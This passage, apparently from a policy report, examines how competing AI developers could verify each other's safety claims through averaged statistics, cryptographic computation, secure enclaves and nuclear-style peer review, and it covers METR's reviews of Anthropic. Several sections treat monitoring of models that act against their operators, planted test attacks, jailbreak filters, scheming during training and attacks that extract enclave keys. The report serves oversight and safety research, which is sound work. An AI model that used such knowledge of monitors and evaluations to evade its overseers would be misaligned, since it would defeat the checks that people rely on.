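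The true mean is 6, so the noise is nearly as large as the mean itself, and the published mean would be negative about one time in nine. The noise does protect E, however. If A to D subtracted their 12 incidents from five times the published mean, their estimate of E's count would have a standard deviation of about 28, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

With 500 firms, one firm could move the mean by at most 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04. The standard deviation would fall to about 0.057, and the published mean would be within 0.12 of the true mean 95 percent of the time. With five firms, that margin would be 12. It would take 57 firms to bring the standard deviation down to 0.5.

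The developers could choose a larger ε, but they would lose much of the protection. At ε = 5, the standard deviation for five firms drops to 1.1, while the permitted factor rises from 2.7 to 148. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up, so four quarterly reports at ε = 1 give only as much protection as one report at ε = 4. The body must also fix the range in advance, so it would count a developer with 50 incidents as having 20.

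Cryptography can hide the five counts from the body that adds them up, but it doesn't reduce what a reader can learn from an exact mean.

### Agri Stats and the chicken processors

Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, did much of what Solomon does, but for American meat processors. The Justice Department and six states sued it, alleging that its reports helped competitors raise prices. Their complaint, published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes the system in detail.

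Processors let Agri Stats download data directly from their accounting systems. For chicken, the data covered everything from hatching to delivery, including wages, feed costs, and the customer and price for every sale. Agri Stats audited the figures and converted them to common categories. Processors received the reports only if they supplied data for all their plants, and participants accounted for at least 90 percent of the chicken market.

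The weekly sales reports contained prices from the week before, and some categories had only two sellers. In one line of a report, for marinated drumsticks in large trays, a processor could see its own price, the industry average, the average among the most expensive quarter, and how much revenue it lost by charging less. It could also see that it ranked seventh of eight sellers, from most to least expensive. It could therefore raise its price without much worry, because nearly all its customers' alternatives cost more.

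Other reports let processors follow each other's output. Agri Stats reported how many breeder chicks each plant had acquired, which indicates chicken production about six months later. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that his company had no reason to expand, because the Agri Stats figures convinced him that "nobody's going to ramp up."

Agri Stats left the plants' names off many of these figures, but it listed the participating plants at the front of each report. An expert could often recognize a plant by an unusual feature of its operations. Figures sometimes ran to four decimal places, so once Tyson's director of competitive intelligence had identified a plant in one report, he could search for the same number in others. Tyson held regular meetings to identify pork plants and called this the "naming process". A Mountaire employee considered identifying plants part of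 her job. Agri Stats knew about the practice and did nothing to stop it, according to the complaint. An account manager also told Cargill how its turkey prices at named grocery chains compared with its competitors'.

The best evidence of harm comes from Marc Rysman, the economist who testified for the government. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) reports that he found chicken processors were almost twice as likely to raise prices that Agri Stats had marked as low as to cut those it had marked as high. In a competitive market, the two should happen about equally often. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits, and Rysman estimated that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. He adjusted for other influences, but the pandemic disrupted meat markets soon afterwards, which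 makes those two estimates less certain. The bacon evidence is more convincing because prices rose more than 20 percent after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell 8.6 percent after it stopped.

Agri Stats settled in May 2026, a week and a half before trial, so no judge decided whether Rysman was right. Private lawsuits have produced mixed results. In October 2026 a federal judge let some turkey buyers take claims against Tyson and another company to trial but ruled for other defendants, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*. PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) reports that in November a judge approved about $90 million in settlements involving six turkey producers.

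### What Agri Stats may still publish

The government's settlement bans the sales reports. Agri Stats may still report production, costs and labor, but mostly as averages for the whole industry or for each quarter of it. It may not reveal who contributed, how many did, or how a customer ranks. It must sell most reports to anyone, including grocery chains and farmers, whom it used to turn away. A monitor will supervise the company for up to seven years. Agri Stats has had to follow these terms since May 18, while the court considers whether to make them final.

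A statistic that covers at least half of an industry's sales must include three or more processors, none with a share above 70 percent. The data must be 45 days old on average, and data that reflect a production decision must come at least 90 days after that decision. These limits are looser than those of the old safety zone and make sense only alongside the ban on price reports and the requirement to sell to everyone, so other companies would be unwise to copy the limits alone. The developers' mean of 6 would satisfy the three-firm minimum and the 70 percent limit, even though four of the firms could calculate E's figure exactly.

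The ban on ranks is the most surprising term, since showing a firm only its own rank is supposed to be discreet. A rank hides competitors' names, but a processor that knew its prices were nearly the lowest could decide to raise them without knowing those names. Refiners rank themselves on energy use and maintenance, where a better rank generally means lower costs, but Agri Stats ranked the highest price first, and some processors based sales bonuses on those ranks.

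Lee Hepner, a lawyer who thinks the government could have won at trial, fears that processors will get around the settlement. In Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, he notes that the settlement doesn't restrict the use of data that companies publish, and argues that they now have a reason to publish more. Publication gives customers the same information as competitors, but it won't prevent coordination if competitors mainly use the data to watch each other's output.

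### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas software company, gave landlords daily rent recommendations for particular apartments. Its software based them on confidential data from competing properties, including leases still in effect. Landlords were free to ignore the recommendations, but the government alleged that the software helped them avoid competing on rent.

Anonymizing the data would not have solved this problem, because RealPage's software took rivals' rents into account without landlords having to see the rents or know whose they were. Under the settlement terms reported in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users. It must also stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and discussing trends based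 on confidential data at its meetings about the software.

The Justice Department (2025) explains that the settlement sets different rules for training the software and using it. With few exceptions, RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The models also may not estimate the effects of location for any area smaller than a state. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that a monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV.

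Developers could have the same problem without sharing any prices. Suppose a neutral body used confidential records from all five to advise each one how long to test a model before launch. No developer would see a rival's schedule, but all five might adopt the same one. The body should report its findings and let each developer decide what to do with them.

### What five developers could benchmark

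Five firms are too few to form peer groups or to add noise without making the figures useless, and usually too few to meet the 25 percent limit. The developers should therefore assume that rivals will eventually trace every figure to the company that supplied it, and should contribute only numbers they could tolerate seeing published under their names. That rules out many figures but leaves some useful measures of how well safety work is done.

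| Class | What the five could compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conclusions | How many have a written safety case for internal use of their models | An answer of none or all five reveals everyone's position |
| Incidents | Days from discovering an incident to containing it | One very slow case can dominate the mean |
| Evaluations | How many test for a particular danger, and how often | Scores for unreleased models would reveal future products |
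| Safeguards and their flaws | Days to fix a reported jailbreak; share of internal agents' traffic that monitoring covers | Attackers would like to know who is slowest |
| Training methods and unreleased capabilities | Nothing | An average of secret methods means little, and a precise one reveals them |
| Commercial plans | Nothing | The antitrust risk remains even with averages |

The first task would be to agree on definitions, which took Solomon years. One developer may record a serious incident whenever a model leaves its sandbox, while another may do so only if something breaks. If E runs nine times as many agents as A, its 18 incidents are the same rate as A's 2. The benchmark should therefore use incidents per million hours of agents' work, adjusted if possible for the work's risk. Solomon could base its standards on data from hundreds of refineries, but nobody has a comparable record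 for AI agents. Only the neutral body should see each developer's hours, because they show how much computing power it uses internally.

An average can also encourage the wrong behavior, since a developer that learns it spends twice as long on testing as its rivals may decide to test less. Solomon compares each refinery with the best performers as well as the average, and the developers should do the same. With only five firms, the best figure belongs to one identifiable company, but a company that fixes jailbreaks in two days has little reason to hide it. Publishing the results would also let customers follow the industry's progress from year to year.

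### Why an average can't test a safety case

B claims in its safety case that it would notice if its model acted against its operators. Suppose all five developers plant test attacks in their own systems and report the share their monitoring catches. If four of them catch every attack and B catches half, the mean is 90 percent, and reviewers who see only the mean have no reason to doubt B's claim.

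Even B's own figure would not be enough to judge its monitoring. The planted attacks might have been too easy, or B might have left out the part of its system where monitoring doesn't work. Solomon can use its own standards and past studies to check a refinery's energy use. Reviewers have no such standards for B's detection rate, so they would have to test the monitoring with their own attacks.

Incident counts are as ambiguous as counts of pilots' reports. E may have more dangerous models than the other four, or just better monitoring. If executives' bonuses depended on the comparison, as some did at the meat processors, the easiest way to improve would be to look less carefully for incidents. A reviewer can tell what a count reflects only by seeing how each company searches for incidents and handles borderline cases.

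A benchmark can still help reviewers decide where to look. If the developers report that they fix serious jailbreaks in two to nine days, and B's repair log shows that B takes nine, the reviewers know that B is the slowest of the five and can ask for the records of its most recent repairs.

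## Computing on confidential data without revealing it

Solomon and Agri Stats saw every client's figures before combining them. Five AI developers might not trust any outsider that much, and a hacker who broke into the intermediary could steal everyone's secrets. Cryptography can remove the need for an intermediary by letting firms calculate a result together while each keeps its own data. A faster alternative is special hardware, a sealed machine that processes data its owner can't read. Both methods hide the inputs during the calculation, but the published result can still reveal them.

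### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the result. Many systems use secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random parts and gives them to different parties.

Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 9 and 2 incidents and want to know only the total. They keep just the last two digits of every sum, so 104 counts as 4. A picks 61 and 17 at random, then chooses 26 so that the three numbers add up to 104. It keeps the 61 and sends the 17 to B and the 26 to C. B and C split their numbers in the same way.

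| | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of A's 4 | 61 | 17 | 26 |
| Parts of B's 9 | 35 | 88 | 86 |
| Parts of C's 2 | 70 | 12 | 20 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 66 | 17 | 32 |

Each firm announces the bottom figure in its column. The three figures add up to 115, which counts as 15, the correct total. B has seen only one part of A's number, a 17, which A would have been just as likely to send if it had had 94 incidents instead of 4. A learns from the total that B and C had 11 incidents between them, but not how many each had. If A and B share their numbers, they can work out C's, but they could do that from the total however it was calculated.

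Addition is easy because each firm works only on its own column. Comparing two hidden numbers requires the firms to exchange several rounds of messages.

### Sugar beets and salaries

*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the first large practical use of the method, an auction of Danish sugar-beet contracts. Several thousand farmers held contracts to supply Danisco, the country's only beet processor. After the European Union cut its subsidies, the contracts needed to move to the farmers who could grow beets most profitably. Each buyer and seller would state how much they wanted to trade at every possible price, and an auctioneer would find the price at which supply met demand.

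The bids would reveal a lot about each farm's finances, and Danisco was renegotiating its contracts with the same farmers. But Danisco could not stay out of the auction, partly because some contracts served as security for debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consulting firm as auctioneer would have been expensive.

Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore jointly acted as the auctioneer. Each farmer's computer split the bids into encrypted parts for three servers. On January 14, 2008, the three organizations connected their laptops and ran the calculation for 1,229 bidders and 4,000 possible prices. The laptops compared total supply with total demand at the middle price, ruled out half the prices and repeated this with the rest, so they needed only about 12 comparisons. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The organizations also avoided a long negotiation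 over who could see the bids and who would be responsible for a leak.

Any two of the three organizations could have read every bid by pooling their parts. Farmers could be fairly confident that this wouldn't happen, because Danisco and the growers had opposing interests. AI developers would need a stricter design, since four of them might share an interest in exposing the fifth. They could split each number into six parts, one for each developer and one for an outside body, with all six needed to recover the number.

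The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used the same technique to measure pay gaps since a pilot in 2015. Employers enter their payroll data into a system that divides it into pieces and masks them with random numbers (Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*, 2023). The council sees only the combined results. Its first report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*). A later round covered 156,000 employees, or 14 percent of the area's workforce (Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*). In 2023 the council reported that the gender gap had shrunk by 30 percent. Participation is voluntary, so some of that change may reflect which employers took part.

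Masking also makes errors harder to catch. Solomon's staff can check what a refinery sends them, but nobody can read a masked payroll and notice that an employer entered monthly salaries as annual ones. Software can reject impossible values, but it can't detect a plausible lie, such as a developer reporting 3 incidents when it had 18.

### Ten drug companies train a shared model

MELLODDY, a European project that ended in 2022, applied similar methods to machine learning. Drug companies use models to predict how a molecule will behave before they pay to test it. Ten companies wanted to learn from each other's test results, most of which were unpatented trade secrets.

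Ten drug companies used federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that all ten trained a shared part of the model, which learned to represent molecules. Each company also kept a private part that predicted the results of its own tests, so its rivals did not learn what it was testing for. After every round of training, a server combined the companies' changes without seeing any one company's contribution.

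That last protection was essential because an attacker who had one company's changes could tell with more than 90 percent accuracy whether the company had used a particular compound. The server's combined figure hid which company had used it, as long as all ten took part in every round. If one dropped out, a rival could compare the model before and after. The project's designers considered adding random noise but found that it made the predictions too inaccurate.

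The companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's results paper. All ten improved their models slightly. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports gains of 4 percent for models that sort molecules into categories and 2 percent for those that predict a quantity. The project measured how much closer each model came to a perfect score, so a 4 percent gain would take a model from 0.70 to about 0.71. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew more, by a median of 12 percent. Predictions about safety and how the body processes a drug improved more than average.

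The project had a budget of about €18.4 million over three years, or €1.8 million per drug company, though public money covered part of it. The budget included research and building the software, so repeating the work should be cheaper. The project has ended, but five companies are now testing the approach on drugs such as antibodies, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

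AI developers could use federated learning to train a shared filter that recognizes jailbreaks, with each developer contributing what it has learned from its own users' conversations. The filter might well be better than any one developer could build alone, but it would not help one developer decide whether another's safety case is sound.

### A sealed machine that proves what it is running

Cryptographic methods slow a calculation down too much to be practical for large AI models. A secure enclave, which is hardware that runs a computation while hiding the data and code from the machine's operator, typically reduces speed by less than 5 percent.

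*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that owns the machine finds only scrambled data there.

Users also need to know which program will read their data. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes and sends them to the user, a process called remote attestation. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with those of software that outsiders have inspected, and sends data only if everything matches.

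Users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret. In their account of the beet auction, Bogetoft and colleagues objected more broadly that a hardware box holds all the data in readable form, which no machine does in multiparty computation, and that somebody has to install, update and administer it. The box is also a single target for attackers. For a model with billions of parameters, though, developers have little choice for now but to use such hardware.

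### Running A's secret test on B's secret model

If A tests B's model through an ordinary interface, B can read A's questions and might train the model to answer them, even by accident. If B gives A the model instead, A gets B's most valuable asset. An enclave can keep both secret:

1. A and B agree on who will rent the machine. That company can switch the machine off but gets no other special powers.
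2. Each company checks the attestation.
3. B provides a fake model that accepts the same commands as the real one, so that A can write its test.
4. A uploads its questions and B uploads its model, along with the code each needs. Either may black out secret passages of its code. Software checks that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine.
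5. Each company reads the rest of the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the companies have chosen, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call.

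The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in its 2.5 family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, supplied questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from a reserve that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. The test ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

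Only AVERI could read the answers to its questions. It graded them and gave Google a confidential report, but no safety score for Gemini became public, according to MINT Research. The pilot did show that the method can work.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions, but the technical report qualifies this claim. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not confirm the operating system's fingerprint because they could not rebuild the system exactly, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the unapproved code and accepted the arrangement, but a direct competitor of Google probably would not.

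A larger model would need many chips working together, which the pilot's designers describe as the next step. In March 2026, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on secure AI evaluations (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). OpenMined also has a two-year, $10.9 million grant for enclave evaluations, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. In another demonstration, EleutherAI and OpenMined let outsiders query a private training dataset without seeing it. Reviewers could use that method to check whether B trained its model on the questions in its own safety tests.

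### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B could publish a fingerprint of its model and later prove that a certain answer came from that model. A could check the proof on its own computer without seeing the model or trusting a chip manufacturer.

Producing the proof takes far more work than producing the answer. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, when the run itself would normally take seconds at most. Verification has since become an active field. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves and other ways to check AI systems.

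A zero-knowledge proof is better suited to public tests, where B wants to prove its model's score without handing over the model. It would not keep A's test secret from B, because B has to run the model on A's questions to produce the proof.

Proofs and attestation could both help reviewers detect whether B changes its model after their review ends. Microsoft already offers a service that lets customers verify which model and instructions are running inside an enclave, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). If B ran its internal agents this way, reviewers could check every day that it was still using the model and monitoring software they had examined, without visiting B or learning anything new about the model or the software.

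### What can still leak or mislead

Test results can reveal what the enclave protects. If A receives every answer from B's unreleased model, A will learn what the model can do and could even distill it. A neutral grader should therefore read the answers instead, as AVERI did, and tell A only whether they support B's claim. B also can't easily fix a failure if it never sees the question that caused it. The grader could describe the type of failure to B and perhaps release a few of the questions, which A would then have to replace.

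Attestation proves which software is running, but not that B has uploaded the right model. B could submit a version with extra safety training while its engineers use a different one. To prevent this, the enclave should record the uploaded model's fingerprint, and reviewers should compare it with that of the model B actually uses. They can trust the second fingerprint only if B's everyday systems also run in enclaves or an inspector checks them.

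In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves that extracts secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. It requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. A and B should therefore keep the machine outside both companies' buildings, which means they have to trust whoever guards it.

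Data can also leak outside the enclave. In the fall of 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in requests to AI services and watched for anyone who tried to use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Andrew Miller, 2026) reports that a company that routes such requests then cut off three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. That does not establish that anyone broke the enclave itself, but B would have reason to ask about everything connected to it.

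### Questions nobody can write in advance

An enclave answers the questions that reviewers have already turned into code. For B's safety case, some of those answers would be valuable.

| Class | What a computation could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conclusions | Whether B's figures follow from its data | Whether B's argument makes sense |
| Incidents | The total for all five developers | What went wrong in each case |
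| Evaluations | How B's model does on questions B has never seen | Whether the questions cover the real danger |
| Safeguards and their flaws | How many of A's secret jailbreaks B's filter stops | Whether some traffic never reaches the filter |
| Training methods and unreleased capabilities | Whether certain material appears in the training data | Why B rewarded what it did |
| Commercial plans | Nothing that a review needs | Nothing that a review needs |

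METR's discovery at Anthropic belongs in the last column of the safeguards row, because nobody would have written a program to check that one setting without first suspecting it.

Reviewers could explore the data by submitting a series of small computations, each based on the last result. But if each approval took as long as in the 2024 pilot, 100 computations would take about 47 hours, with staff from both companies on the call throughout. The companies could save time by approving categories of computations in advance, but B's lawyers would then have to anticipate what a rival might learn by combining many answers that each look harmless.

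An enclave might suit only part of Apollo Research's proposal for reviewing training runs, which MINT Research summarizes. Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate versions of a model, because scheming might appear partway through training and be hidden by the end. A developer could run a fixed set of these tests itself, and an enclave could keep the questions secret. Apollo also wants to examine how the developer responded to warning signs, including what it saw each time it changed the training data and what it did next. For that, a reviewer has to read the records and ask the engineers why they made each change.

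## Sending in outside inspectors or visiting peers

Since 1980, American nuclear power companies have let engineers from other companies watch their staff work, read their records and question the staff about both. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that the companies fund and govern, organizes the visits. No other industry has gone as far with peer review among operators.

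The companies founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage, but nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island an effective warning. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards.

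### How a plant visit works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Before the visit, INPO staff study the plant's records of equipment failures, mistakes and repairs to decide where to look. A team of about 15 to 20 people then spends two weeks on site. The team includes permanent INPO employees and peers from other utilities, such as a shift manager or a maintenance supervisor.

The team watches control room crews handle emergencies on a simulator, follows operators on their rounds and watches mechanics take a pump apart. Members write down what they see, check the facts with the plant's staff and compare them with INPO's performance objectives. These objectives go beyond what the law requires, so a team can criticize a plant that has broken no rule.

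Afterwards, INPO gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 4, for significant operational problems. It also sends the company a confidential report on the plant's strengths and weaknesses and discusses it with the chief executive. The company replies with a plan for fixing the problems, and the next team checks whether the plan worked. INPO passes useful lessons to other plants, usually without naming the plant they came from.

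Visiting peers also bring good ideas back to their own plants, which the industry considers one of the main benefits. When a supervisor from Georgia learns a better way to maintain pumps at a plant in Illinois, both plants become safer and neither loses a customer. But B would lose a trade secret if A's engineer learned a better way to train models there.

### Why chief executives pay attention

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the best account of INPO's early years, describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives one another's grades. An executive could ignore a critical report in private, but found it much harder to sit among peers who knew that his plant was among the worst. His peers had reason to press him, because another serious accident could turn the public against all their plants, which is the shared danger the book's title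 refers to.

Insurance adds financial pressure. INPO shares its grades with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premiums. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law requires every reactor owner to help pay, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board of directors to criticize the company's management, and within months both its chief executive and its president had left. Rees concludes that INPO owed much of its influence to the NRC. Executives listened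 to their peers partly because the NRC could close the plant if they didn't.

### Reviews across borders

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl persuaded operators in other countries to copy the American system. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, with members on both sides of the Cold War. It now has about 130 members and sends teams from several countries to review plants. Like INPO, it keeps its reports confidential, but no single regulator backs it.

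In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran their plants and paid little attention to design, so a team could have approved of the operators' work without checking whether the seawall was high enough. WANO's members then agreed to review every plant every four years and to extend the reviews to emergency planning and some aspects of design. Reviewers of an AI developer could make the same mistake if they checked that B's staff follow their monitoring procedures but not whether the procedures would stop a more capable model.

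### Whether the visits made plants safer

Automatic emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The average reactor produced about 56 percent of its maximum possible output in 1980 and has produced around 90 percent since the early 2000s, partly because it breaks down less often.

Rees credits INPO with much of the early progress, and the interviews in his book make a persuasive case that executives changed their behavior because of it. But every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators got better training and simulators. The industry's lobbying group, NEI, credits the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and INPO in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). INPO's own Jeff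 Place gives the utilities' teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

By contrast, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, Responsible Care, originally had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Companies adopted it after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies. Peer pressure probably needs inspections and consequences to work.

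INPO's worst known failure to spot a problem was at Davis-Besse, the plant whose near-accident in 1977 had gone largely unheeded. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The hole had grown over several years, and both INPO's teams and NRC inspectors had visited during that time without finding it. Visitors see what happens during their two weeks and what the plant's records contain, and nobody had properly cleaned and inspected the lid.

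### What the public can't see

INPO publishes neither its grades nor its plant reports, so people who live near a plant can't find out how INPO rated it. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them because INPO did not customarily make such material public. INPO argued that companies would speak less frankly if outsiders could read the results, which is probably true. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether INPO is too lenient.

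INPO's governance gives some reason to question its inspectors' independence. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and it elected INPO's president. Executives of the inspected companies were therefore in charge of the inspectors, although no single company could dismiss the inspectors.

The NRC makes this secrecy easier to accept by publishing its own rating of every reactor. The rating has five categories, and a reactor in the lowest must shut down. In one annual review, NRC officials named Hope Creek in New Jersey and Watts Bar in Tennessee among the plants that had fallen short of the top category. NRC inspectors can also read INPO's reports at the plants, and the two bodies jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which other countries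 review under an international treaty. American AI developers have no regulator that publishes a comparable rating, so a peer panel's secret grade might be the only one they receive.

### Why AI developers are a harder case

When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly and sold electricity at prices set by state officials, so they could help each other without losing business. Many plants have since moved into competitive wholesale markets, and Catherine Hausman found in a 2014 study that safety did not get worse with the move. Peer review can therefore work despite some competition. But power plants all sell the same electricity, while AI developers compete mainly on secret improvements to their products.

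The oil industry is a closer match because its companies compete hard and guard their technology. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modeled on INPO and independent of the industry's lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The industry instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that group. The center's members commission audits, but the center has never gained INPO's authority over chief executives.

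AI developers also lack the utilities' shared financial risk. An accident at B might bring a regulatory crackdown on all five, but it might also send B's customers to A. A mutual insurance fund could create shared risk. Suppose the five agreed to split equally any damages beyond the responsible company's own insurance. If B's model caused $2 billion of such damage, A would owe $400 million, so A would have a financial reason to make sure B's monitoring worked. Careful developers would object to paying for reckless ones, so the fund should charge companies with poor reviews more and refuse to cover any company that won't allow a review.

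A meeting of chief executives like INPO's would need more care in AI than in nuclear power, because five leaders discussing one another's safety problems could easily move on to launch dates. An antitrust lawyer should run the meeting and limit it to each company's grade, its overdue repairs and its answers to questions about them. INPO could choose peers from dozens of utilities, but a team visiting B could draw them from only four companies, all direct rivals of B.

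The staged emergency transfers best. The visitors could plant a misbehaving agent in B's systems without telling the engineers on duty, then measure how long the engineers take to notice it and shut it down. This would test the people as well as the software without revealing anything about how B trains its models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers have so far preferred inspectors who don't compete with them. Before METR received employee-like access at Anthropic, it reviewed the company's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covered models up to July 15. It raised the estimated risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

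Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the confidential version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

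Anthropic had left some examples out of its public report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report alone would therefore give readers too favorable an impression, and those who also read METR's review would know that the monitoring was weaker but could not check how much weaker. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so even an uncensored review can rest on evidence that readers can't see.

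The review also covered only the section on misalignment, so its favorable opinion is little evidence that the rest of the safety case is sound. The August report disclosed that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractors' chats. That failure fell outside the section reviewed.

METR saw much more in its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been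 surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

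Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would want to know how a company speeds up its research. But the private version showed why someone outside the company needs to read such a report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. Brinsa notes that its private central estimate was just below two, and that it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

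A second team with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public. If the two teams disagreed, readers would at least know that the evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

### Problems that inspections bring to light

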